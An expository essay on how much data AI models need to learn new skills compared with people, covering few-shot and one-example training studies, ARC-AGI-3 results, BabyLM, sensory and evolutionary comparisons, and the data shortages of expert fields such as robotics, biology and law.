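The easiest way to teach a model is to put the material in the prompt. A fair test of this requires a subject that the model can't have seen in pretraining. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Models receive several hundred pages of reference material written by a field linguist and must translate between Kalamang and English.

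On chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference, the best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, Google claimed roughly human-level translation into Kalamang.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) disputed that these results show a model can read an explanation of a language and then use it. They separated the book's grammatical explanations from its translated example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences. They also got comparable results by fine-tuning an ordinary translation model on those sentences alone.

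The models did learn something new, since Kalamang words can't be guessed. But they learned it from matched examples, much as older translation systems do, and got little from the grammar rules. This matters for expert fields, where handbooks often have plenty of explanation but few worked cases.

### A thousand worked solutions

Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, can also work with surprisingly little data. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. *s1* (2025) used a similar method, with 1,000 examples selected from a pool of 59,000.

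More data did not necessarily do better:

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2% | 58.3% |
| LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1% | 72.8% |

Ye and colleagues highlight a 40.5-point advantage over models trained on 100 times more data. That comparison is with a model fine-tuned on NuminaMath, which performed worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The advantage over the model fine-tuned on OpenThoughts is 14.5 points, which is still impressive.

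The count of 817 examples also excludes much of the data behind the result. The team chose the problems from tens of millions of candidates, using other models to discard the easy ones. Some of the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. LIMO therefore shows that a capable model can learn a way of working from a few hundred good demonstrations, but not that a field with only 817 records could have produced those demonstrations or that its existing records would be as useful. In a separate comparison on 500 problems, the best-written solutions led to an AIME score about 15 points higher than the worst-written ones.

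### One problem and a million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single geometry problem. They used reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, which was 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems, including the geometry problem, gave the same score.

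Training on only a different problem, about wind pressure on a sail, worked about as well. Before training, the model usually got every step of this problem right except the last, which was calculating the cube root of 2,048. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on the problem within 100 training steps, but its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps after that. Much later, it began to fill its answers to the training problem with multilingual gibberish, while its answers to the test problems stayed readable.

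The model trained on a single problem, making 1,024 attempts per step, and didn't overfit until about step 1,400, after some 1.4 million attempts. The number of problems is the relevant sample size for a field that has few problems but can easily check attempts automatically. If a person has to grade every attempt, the relevant sample size is the number of attempts.

### Eliciting old skills or learning new ones

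Many researchers think that experiments like the last two mostly elicit skills the model already had, and that the model learns from the training to use them reliably, write longer solutions and give its answer in the expected form. Ye and colleagues themselves hold this view, and argue that a small set of demonstrations suffices only when pretraining has supplied the knowledge the task requires.

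Ye and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and size as Qwen2.5, but its pretraining data included less good mathematics and code. It scored 10.0 percent on AIME, against 57.1 percent for Qwen2.5. This is good evidence that pretraining matters, though they don't give Qwen1.5's score before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much the examples helped it.

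The one-problem experiment gives more direct evidence, because Wang and colleagues also changed or removed the reward:

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Reward for the listed answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward for a wrong answer, 4 | 57.0% |
| Reward for an absurd answer, 929725 | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a term that encourages varied output | 63.4% |

(These are the best scores each run reached at any point in training, which flatters all of them.)

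Without any reward, the model gained 27.4 of the 38.8 points. It can't have learned mathematics from a term that only makes its output more varied. It probably stopped making formatting mistakes. On one test problem, for example, the model had repeated a meaningless word before training and never given an answer. Wang and colleagues confirm that correcting the format explains much of the improvement, including when they trained on the full set, but they find that training on some problems, including the one used here, produces gains beyond that.

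The gains were also much smaller on a different model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8 to 45.8 percent with the same single problem, and to only 43.2 percent with all 1,209 problems. If the sail problem taught mathematics, Llama should have benefited more, since it had plenty of room to improve. Tan and colleagues' much larger training sets didn't produce broad skills either. Their models improved on unseen mathematics but hardly at all on code or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

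An experiment would have to meet three stricter conditions to show that a model has learned something new. The model should fail the task beforehand even after many attempts, so that better formatting or more reliable use of an old skill can't explain the gain. The material being learned should be missing from its pretraining data. Its performance should also depend on the content of the examples, so that false examples make it worse or teach it something false. Learning Kalamang words comes close to meeting all three conditions. Training on the sail problem fails the first, and the results of reward-free training cast doubt on whether it meets the third.

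The distinction isn't always sharp, because a model can combine familiar steps into a method it has never used. In practice, elicitation may be all a user needs. But competition mathematics is one of the best-documented subjects on the web, so these experiments provide little evidence about how many examples a model would need in a field its pretraining data barely covers.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

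François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough practice data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, and at a fixed level of skill, his formula is the average over many tasks of

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

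Priors are what the system knows before it starts the task, experience is what it sees while learning the task, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from that experience. Dorner's 1/S has only experience in the denominator. Chollet's version also penalises a system for its priors, which are the main difficulty in judging a pretrained model.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around this idea. In the first version, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids linked by a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that people and machines start with similar prior knowledge. Models now solve almost all of these puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified a score of 98 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

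ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with several levels and no instructions. A player has to find out by acting what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. Under the rule published at launch, a system's score for each level is the number of actions taken by people playing for the first time, divided by the number the system takes, squared. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and one that never finishes gets none. This makes the test an unusually direct measure of sample efficiency, with actions as the samples.

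### From 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months

The foundation's verified results on games that it keeps from the public show very fast progress:

| Date (2026) | System | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | launch test | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | verified test | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

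(The 0.50 percent comes from an April revision of the foundation's paper. The March version gave 0.37 percent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as the best score.)

The last two rows are for the same model on the same day, with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, carries out its actions and manages the record of what has happened. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the foundation treats its 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only with those features. The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 percent therefore comes from the harness, and comparing 99.9 with the earlier scores would exaggerate progress over time.

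The model's weights were identical across harnesses, so it could already learn the games about as efficiently as people when the software around it handled its history well. Much of its shortfall on the Standard harness seems to come from how it keeps track of a long game.

It's harder to say whether training on similar puzzles accounts for the rise from 0.5 percent. Developers knew the format from March and could have built thousands of similar games for reinforcement learning. The version of OpenAI's o3 that did well on the first ARC-AGI test in 2024 had been trained on most of that test's public training puzzles. But the scored games are hidden, and a player can't win an unfamiliar game in few actions by memorising other games. Practice could still teach a model which controls to try first, what goals are common and how to explore without wasting moves.

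The score can't settle the question, because it counts only the actions taken inside the test. In Chollet's terms, it measures experience and leaves out most of the priors. Practice on a million similar games would raise the score, but the score wouldn't reflect that practice. The results do show that current systems can learn new games of this kind from about as little experience as people need. To show that the ability is more general, the foundation would have to test models on games built on principles that developers hadn't anticipated, or developers would have to publish how much practice their models had on game-like tasks. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, an AI with general human-level ability.

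### What learning in the prompt lacks

In ARC-AGI-3, as in the Kalamang test, a model learns without any change to its weights. This is fast and needs little data, but the material must fit in the model's context window. A grammar book fits in a recent model's window, while the case files of a hospital department or the full history of a large engineering project may not. Context-management tools can summarise older material to make room, but a summary may omit a detail that later matters.

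What a model learns during a conversation is lost afterward because the next conversation starts from the same weights. A model that worked out a company's accounting rules on Monday has to read them again on Tuesday. Saved notes help if a person or program chooses the right things to record, but they don't build up the way an employee's experience does over a year, because they have to share the model's limited context window. A developer has to fine-tune the model to make the learning permanent, so the number of examples fine-tuning requires still matters.

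Models also do worse when the supplied material is far from what they know. *CL-bench* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, tests this with 500 documents or collections of documents that domain experts wrote or adapted. They include invented rule systems, unfamiliar procedures and experimental data from which the model has to infer a law. The prompt contains everything needed to answer. Ten leading models solved 17.2 percent of the 1,899 tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every item on a detailed checklist, so the scores are lower than they would be with partial credit. GPT-5.1 is also from 2025, and newer models may well do better, given the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3.

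Forethought gives one explanation for this weakness. Today's models understand a concept like the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code that use it in different ways, and would have learned much less from the original paper alone. A new technique has no such literature, so a model that reads the only paper about it will probably understand it less deeply. Forethought doesn't test this argument, but it fits the Kalamang result, in which the models learned from the example sentences and got almost nothing from the explanations.

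## How machine and human learning compare

People often learn a new technique from one good paper, which is the usual proof that much higher sample efficiency is possible. How far ahead of machines they are depends heavily on what one counts as training data.

### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, which gives around 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a million-fold.

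The human estimate is about right. Someone exposed to 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day would take in about 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, over 18 years. A million-fold difference would require a training corpus of 280 trillion tokens, and published corpus sizes are well below that. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, Meta 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, Alibaba 36 trillion for Qwen3 and Meta 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. The largest of these is about 140,000 times the human figure. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and developers of closed models may use more.

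But Patel's word rate may be too high for children. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, cite an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, while Patel's rate implies almost 12 million. Over 18 years, a child would get 48 to 168 million tokens at the lower rates, and 40 trillion is 240,000 to 830,000 times as much. A range of 100,000 to a million is therefore reasonable.

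This ratio doesn't compare how much data people and models need to reach the same level of performance. A frontier model is trained on text about tax law, organic chemistry and forty languages, which is far more than an 18-year-old has studied. Some readers of Dwarkesh Patel's essay also objected that people would do far worse than models at predicting the next token, the task behind the scaling laws he uses. And because developers overtrain their models, 40 trillion tokens may be far more than a model needed.

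### Models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, makes a fairer comparison by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text, slightly more than the highest estimate of what a child hears by age 12. A smaller track allows 10 million. More than half of the first official corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40 percent came from sources meant or suitable for children.

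The best entries in the first round used a variant of BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winners outscored Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. But the contest tests grammar and fairly simple language understanding, with separate fine-tuning for some tasks. Llama 2 would still be a better choice for answering questions about history.

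The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next token. Many entrants have instead tried curriculum learning, which presents easy text before hard text, as parents supposedly do, but it has mostly failed. Choosing which words to hide based on the model's errors has worked better.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest published results. The contest limited entrants to ten passes over the text because extra passes had favoured teams with more computation. In the 100-million-word track, the winner on language tasks, a diffusion model, scored 58.4, below the 63.0 scored by GPT-BERT when retrained under the same limit. In the 10-million-word track, the score improved slightly, from 57.3 to 58.3. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) keeps the 100-million-word limit for the current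 round.

Some of the 2025 models did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a test of picking the grammatical sentence from two similar ones. They did worse than Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares BLiMP results across rounds. GPT-BERT chose the right sentence 81 percent of the time after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent.

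The 86 percent figure makes the model look slightly more sample-efficient than it is. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, which a much larger language model wrote, so the 100 million words contain some of what the larger model had learned from its own data. GPT-BERT also made several passes over its text, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

The models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists argue about. A version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent on a test of these and did barely better than chance at judging how English forms questions. Training on 50 million words didn't help with questions. Children reach roughly adult-like syntax by about age five.

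The organisers looked into replacing fine-tuning with prompts that contain no worked examples, but Charpentier and colleagues found that robust in-context learning also does not emerge from so little text. They cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A frontier model can learn a new task from a handful of examples partly because it was trained on more words than any child will hear.

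A model trained on about as many words as a child hears gets most of the way to an adult's score on basic grammar, so there is no 100,000-fold gap in that area. The gap appears with rare constructions and quick learning. The usual explanations are that children have richer senses, an evolutionary head start and larger brains.

### What the senses add

Children see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as a language model. He calculated that 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, deliver about 1.15 million gigabytes over 16,000 waking hours. He put a text corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 20,000 gigabytes.

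LeCun's figure for the fibres is too high. From measurements on guinea pigs, Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres, or 10 bits per fibre where LeCun has 80. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second might add only 20 percent. By age 12, after some 200 million waking seconds, this gives

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8) = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}.$$

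A corpus of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, if each token carries roughly 4 bits. A child still receives about 15 times as much data.

Patel counts everything a person senses by adulthood as only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean the model has taken in more data than the person. A total of 100 billion is about 260 tokens, or 1,000 bits, per waking second, less than a ten-thousandth of what the retina sends. The disagreement is about how far sensory data can be compressed. Most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier, and nobody knows how much of the rest helps a child learn to reason or speak.

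Evidence from blind people suggests that the quantity of visual data explains little of why humans learn from fewer examples than models do. Byrnes notes that people who are blind or deafblind from birth are about as competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He estimates that vision makes up over 99 percent of sensory data, though he hasn't checked the figure and calls the calculation controversial. If he is right, a blind child learns to think and talk from less than a sixth as many bits as the text corpus contains. Touch, hearing and movement might still be unusually informative. A full comparison would also have to count the images and video that models train on.

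(Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. He gives no measurement, and signed conversation is language too.)

Adding pictures hasn't yet made small models more sample-efficient either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that BabyLM introduced a set of images with text in its second round, and that no entry that year beat the organisers' own image-and-text models. The one entry in 2025 did much worse than the organisers' models. Charpentier and colleagues think the supplied image data may be partly to blame, so these results are weak evidence against learning from images. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a separate contest on the question.

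### What evolution could have stored

Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the newborn's brain, while a language model starts from random weights. On this view, evolution is comparable to pretraining, and childhood learning only to fine-tuning.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such pretraining. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which takes 2 bits to record because there are four possible letters. That comes to 750 megabytes, a quarter of the 3 gigabytes Patel gives, and it has to encode the rest of the body as well as the brain. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The genome's size limits how much can pass to the next generation through it, no matter how many animals lived and died beforehand.

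This rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a trained model. Evolution could still matter, because a few hundred lines of code can specify a learning algorithm, and a good one can save an enormous amount of data. Patel accepts this and suggests that evolution found the brain's equivalent of hyperparameters and loss functions. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist Patel interviewed, thinks the loss functions were the more important discovery.

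Curiosity is a plausible example, since a reward for finding something new takes little space to encode. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 used such rewards to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, including some on which earlier systems had scored almost nothing. But it needed far more play than any person gets, so curiosity alone isn't enough to match human sample efficiency.

### Larger brains

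The brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, 20 times Patel's figure for the number of parameters in a frontier model. Larger models need less data. Lifespan limits how much an animal can experience, so it makes sense that brains evolved to be very large networks that learn from small datasets.

This would close more of the gap for a more heavily overtrained model. As calculated earlier from the Chinchilla law, unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 7 for a compute-optimal model and up to about 200 for a heavily overtrained one. The larger reduction would shrink a 140,000-fold difference to about 700-fold.

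However, this extrapolates far beyond any experiment. If each synapse counts as one parameter, a person with 280 million tokens and 100 trillion synapses has about 0.000003 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 20, and the law already fits badly below 0.4. It's also unclear whether a synapse is equivalent to one parameter. One study needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron, which suggests that counting synapses underestimates the brain's parameter count. Byrnes replies that much of this detail probably does nothing useful, just as a transistor has complicated physics but works as a switch. He also points out that circuits in the cortex look nothing like transformer layers, so a formula for transformers may be of little use for understanding brains.

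### A game without familiar cues

People learn quickly largely because of knowledge they already have when a task begins. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a platform game in which the player, given no instructions, has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then redrew the game to remove familiar cues without changing the solution. Each version had 120 paid players, all new to the game.

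| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (enemy and spikes look like treats) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects are hidden among coloured decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
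| All of the visual cues are gone | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Because of these dropouts, the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

General knowledge helped players more than specific facts. They did worse when they couldn't tell which parts of the screen were objects, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike, than when they didn't know that a key opens a door. Infants show some of this general knowledge within months of birth, but the experiment can't show whether they inherit it or learn it very early.

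Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game that it could solve. People needed about 3,000 actions to solve this game with familiar pictures and about 6,500 without them. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases. It learned more slowly only when similar things no longer looked similar, because its type of network is built to treat a pattern the same way anywhere on the screen.

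Removing the pictures cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Nobody tried the harshest version on the smaller game, but even if it increased the number of actions elevenfold, as it did the time on the larger game, people would still be ahead by a factor of about 120. Players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. The agent dates from 2017, before most of the gains in sample efficiency on Atari. Prior knowledge explains a large part of the difference in this game, but the experiment does not show whether it explains all of it.

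Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space and put a princess on the screen. All the human players assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, while an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Learning to drive

Patel's driving example has the same problem of what to count. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. Patel says that even if the teenager's 16 years of life count as training, the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. Assuming an average of 30 miles an hour, the comparison looks like this:

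| | Hours driven | Relative to 20 hours of practice | Relative to 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Patel's range fits Tesla but is too high for Waymo. Neither company's figure is a proper sample count, because fleet miles include ordinary service and testing, and a company may train on only a small part of them. But Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles. The companies' systems also need to handle rare accidents more reliably than a new driver does, and neither a teenager nor a machine can learn much about those from a few hours of practice.

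The limited memory of the car's computer may explain part of the remaining gap. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes, while a typical server for a large language model has around 1,100. At 4 bits each, 16 gigabytes can hold at most 32 billion parameters, about 3,000 times fewer than the brain's synapses. If driving follows something like the Chinchilla law, a model this small needs much more data than a larger one to reach a given level of performance, and it cannot reach some levels no matter how much data it has.

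This is a sensible argument, but no one has tested it with a brain-sized driving model. It also doesn't explain the similar gap in robotics. According to Patel, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI systems trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one. A robot arm bolted to a bench can use a computer in the next room, so a shortage of onboard memory is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

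Byrnes argues that the difference between human and machine learning is real even when the machine also gets prior experience. He imagines a developer giving a learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving. If any known algorithm could become a competent driver this way, he argues, someone would have done it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The size of the computer required may be part of the reason nobody has, though Byrnes doubts it.

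### The cost of the next skill

Most of the 140,000-fold difference in tokens comes from a flawed comparison. It compares a person with no specialist knowledge to a model trained on almost every subject, and it counts text that developers used because it was cheap. The more serious difference is in how much teaching a learner needs after its general education. Patel argues that a pretrained model needs hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria for each new skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without 100 professors. Evolution and childhood can't explain this difference, because the model also starts with prior learning, from its pretraining.

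His evidence is mainly the job listings and revenue of companies that sell expert data. These show how much data developers buy, which may be much more than they need. A developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so it has little reason to find out whether 50 experts would have been enough.

Models can also learn some new things from little data. They can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. In the Kalamang test, where a person and the models studied the same materials, the best models of 2023 reached 87 percent of the person's score when translating into English and 80 percent when translating into Kalamang. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, and the gap it shows is far smaller than a thousand-fold.

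The Kalamang test doesn't require the learning to last, though. Humans have the clearest advantage when learning must last, or when the skill is physical or very different from anything in the training data. A colleague can correct a new employee's mistake once and expect the employee to remember, while a developer may need many examples and thousands of graded attempts to make the same change in a model's weights.

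Nobody has properly measured how much more data pretrained models need than educated people to learn an unfamiliar job. A good test would give both the same job, set one standard of reliability, and count the examples and corrections each needed to meet it without notes. Until someone runs such a test, Patel's "thousands to millions" is a guess for the skills that matter most to employers.

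## How data-poor expert domains differ from internet text

Language models learn mostly from what people chose to publish, and much skilled work is never published. A nurse who notices a patient getting worse rarely writes down how she knew. A data-poor domain is a field with few usable records of skilled work, where new ones are slow or costly to make.

### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This estimate excludes text too poor to train on. It is also adjusted upward by a factor of 2 to 5 for the value of training on the same text more than once, so the number of unique tokens is roughly 60 to 150 trillion.

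They expected developers to be using all of this text sometime between 2026 and 2032. A rough check gives a similar answer. Training computation for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so by the square-root rule used earlier, compute-optimal token counts grow about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who starts from the 40 trillion tokens of Llama 4 Scout in 2025 would reach 300 trillion in about two and a half years.

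Two years earlier, the same team had predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It later raised its estimate of the supply because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and papers, and because models can train on the same text several times. The supply of useful text therefore depends partly on how well developers filter and reuse it.

The total stock of text hardly matters for a small field. Filtered Basque web text comes to about 100 million tokens, roughly one three-millionth of the stock. Villalobos and colleagues also leave out private text, which includes much of what professionals write at work. Private text raises legal problems and is scattered among companies with competing interests.

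### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley:

- A developer short of *quantity* needs more of what it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more programming exercises of the same difficulty.
- A developer short of *quality* has examples of the right skill, but mediocre ones. It might have thousands of hurried answers to hard mathematics problems and need careful step-by-step solutions.
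- A developer short of *coverage* has no examples of the skill. Forethought mentions operating factory machines, and building a financial model in Excel when every file in the collection is a finished model.

A large dataset can still contain very few examples of some cases. For instance, a hospital might have 100,000 chest X-rays, only three of which show a certain rare tumour.

Repeated passes over the data, larger models and ensembles mainly make up for having too few examples. They get more out of the examples a developer has, which doesn't help much if none of them shows the skill.

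### When a shortage matters

A record of only the finished product leaves the learner to work out the process. A finished Excel model, for example, contains the formulas but not the order in which the analyst built them, the assumptions she dropped, or how she noticed that the balance sheet didn't balance.

A model can learn by trial and error if its attempts can be checked quickly and cheaply. One language model that trained on a single mathematics problem made about 1.4 million attempts. At one second per check, one computer could check them all in 16 days, but if each check were a week-long laboratory experiment, a laboratory running a thousand at a time would need 27 years.

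A simulator can replace slow real-world trials only where it is accurate. Engineers can simulate a rigid block sliding down a ramp quite accurately, but crumpled cloth is much harder, and nobody can simulate a whole living cell well enough to replace most experiments.

Models can also learn about a data-poor field from data in richer ones. When very little Python code was available, pretraining on English helped as much as adding over a thousand times that amount of code. This kind of transfer works well for contract law, which consists of English prose and familiar ideas such as debts and deadlines, but less well for using a pipette.

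Records may also exist but belong to someone who won't share them. Forethought notes that companies selling AI to businesses usually promise never to train on their customers' data, because a customer's records may give it an edge over competitors. Forethought expects this to change once AI is much more capable. A developer could then pay more for the records than the owner's expected future profits, or train a model for that company's exclusive use. Forethought concedes that executives may hold out for more money, employees may resist training their replacements, and the law may delay some uses.

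New data could accumulate quickly if people agreed to record their work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce 300 years of experience in four months. At 40 hours a week, that is about 700,000 hours. Highly specialised roles would take longer because only one person may be doing the job.

### Four fields compared

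Robot manipulation means handling objects with a mechanical arm or hand. The robotics company Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the amount collected so far at millions of hours. Villalobos and colleagues count one second of video as about 30 tokens. By that conversion, 270,000 hours is 29 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the text stock, and three million hours would be about a thousandth. (The conversion leaves out joint positions and forces, which the robot also needs.)

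These recordings do show the process, but according to Patel, they aren't enough for open-ended work. If so, a robot would not learn a manual trade from the Forethought volunteers' 700,000 hours without a more sample-efficient algorithm, which Forethought expects automated researchers to find first.

Laboratory biology has some enormous datasets but is still data-poor in many areas. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, contains measurements of gene activity in 100 million cells, but the cells come from 50 cancer cell lines and about 1,100 drug treatments, which makes at most 55,000 combinations. The number of combinations is the more relevant sample size for predicting how a new kind of cell responds to a new drug. The dataset also has no healthy cells. Published papers, meanwhile, rarely describe failed experiments or the small adjustments that made a procedure work.

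Rare programming languages can have very little public code. A language with 10,000 public files of 1,000 tokens each, for example, would have only 10 million tokens. But anyone with a compiler and some tests can check a new program within seconds, and most programming concepts carry over from other languages.

In law and finance, finished documents are plentiful. Harvard's Caselaw Access Project has put 6.7 million American court decisions online, and listed companies publish their accounts. But the drafts, rejected arguments and confidential advice behind them stay in private files. Patel reports job advertisements for legal experts to write realistic securities filings and merger documents, which suggests that developers can't obtain enough real examples.

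| | Robot manipulation | Laboratory biology | Rare programming languages | Law and finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, 2025–26 | 270,000 hours at one company; millions of hours in all | 100 million cells, but 55,000 combinations, in one large dataset | Often only millions of tokens | Millions of public documents |
| Main shortage | Quantity and coverage | Coverage | Quantity | Coverage of the process |
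| What the records show | Process | Mostly results | Mostly finished code | Mostly finished documents |
| Time to check a result | Seconds to minutes, plus resetting the scene | Days to months | Seconds | Hours of an expert's time, or years for the outcome |
| Simulation | Good for rigid objects, poor for soft ones | Poor for most experiments | Unnecessary, since code runs on any computer | Partial |
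| Transfer from richer fields | Good for recognising objects, weak for movement | Good for facts, weak for handling | Strong | Strong for language, weaker for judgement |
| Who has the records | Mostly robotics companies | Public databases and drug companies | Mostly the public | Firms and their clients |

The lower rows are rough judgements, and each field contains exceptions. They suggest that the amount of data is a poor guide to how hard a shortage is to overcome. A rare programming language may have the least data of the four fields and still be the easiest for a model to improve at, because the model can practise and get immediate feedback on its errors.

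### How performance falls with rarity

Fields differ in many ways besides how much text they have, so researchers can isolate the effect of scarcity better by comparing common and rare subjects within the same training data. The rare subjects are called the long tail. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) includes niche expertise and languages with little text in this group, and reports that models often give fluent but false answers about such subjects when they should express uncertainty.

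Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55 percent when there were about 10,000, an average gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

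Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the rarest facts. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy dropped a lot on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, which the original model had mostly got wrong too. This is good evidence that the documents themselves matter, although the method of counting them is crude. In a manual check, only about 60 percent of the documents contained any relevant information.

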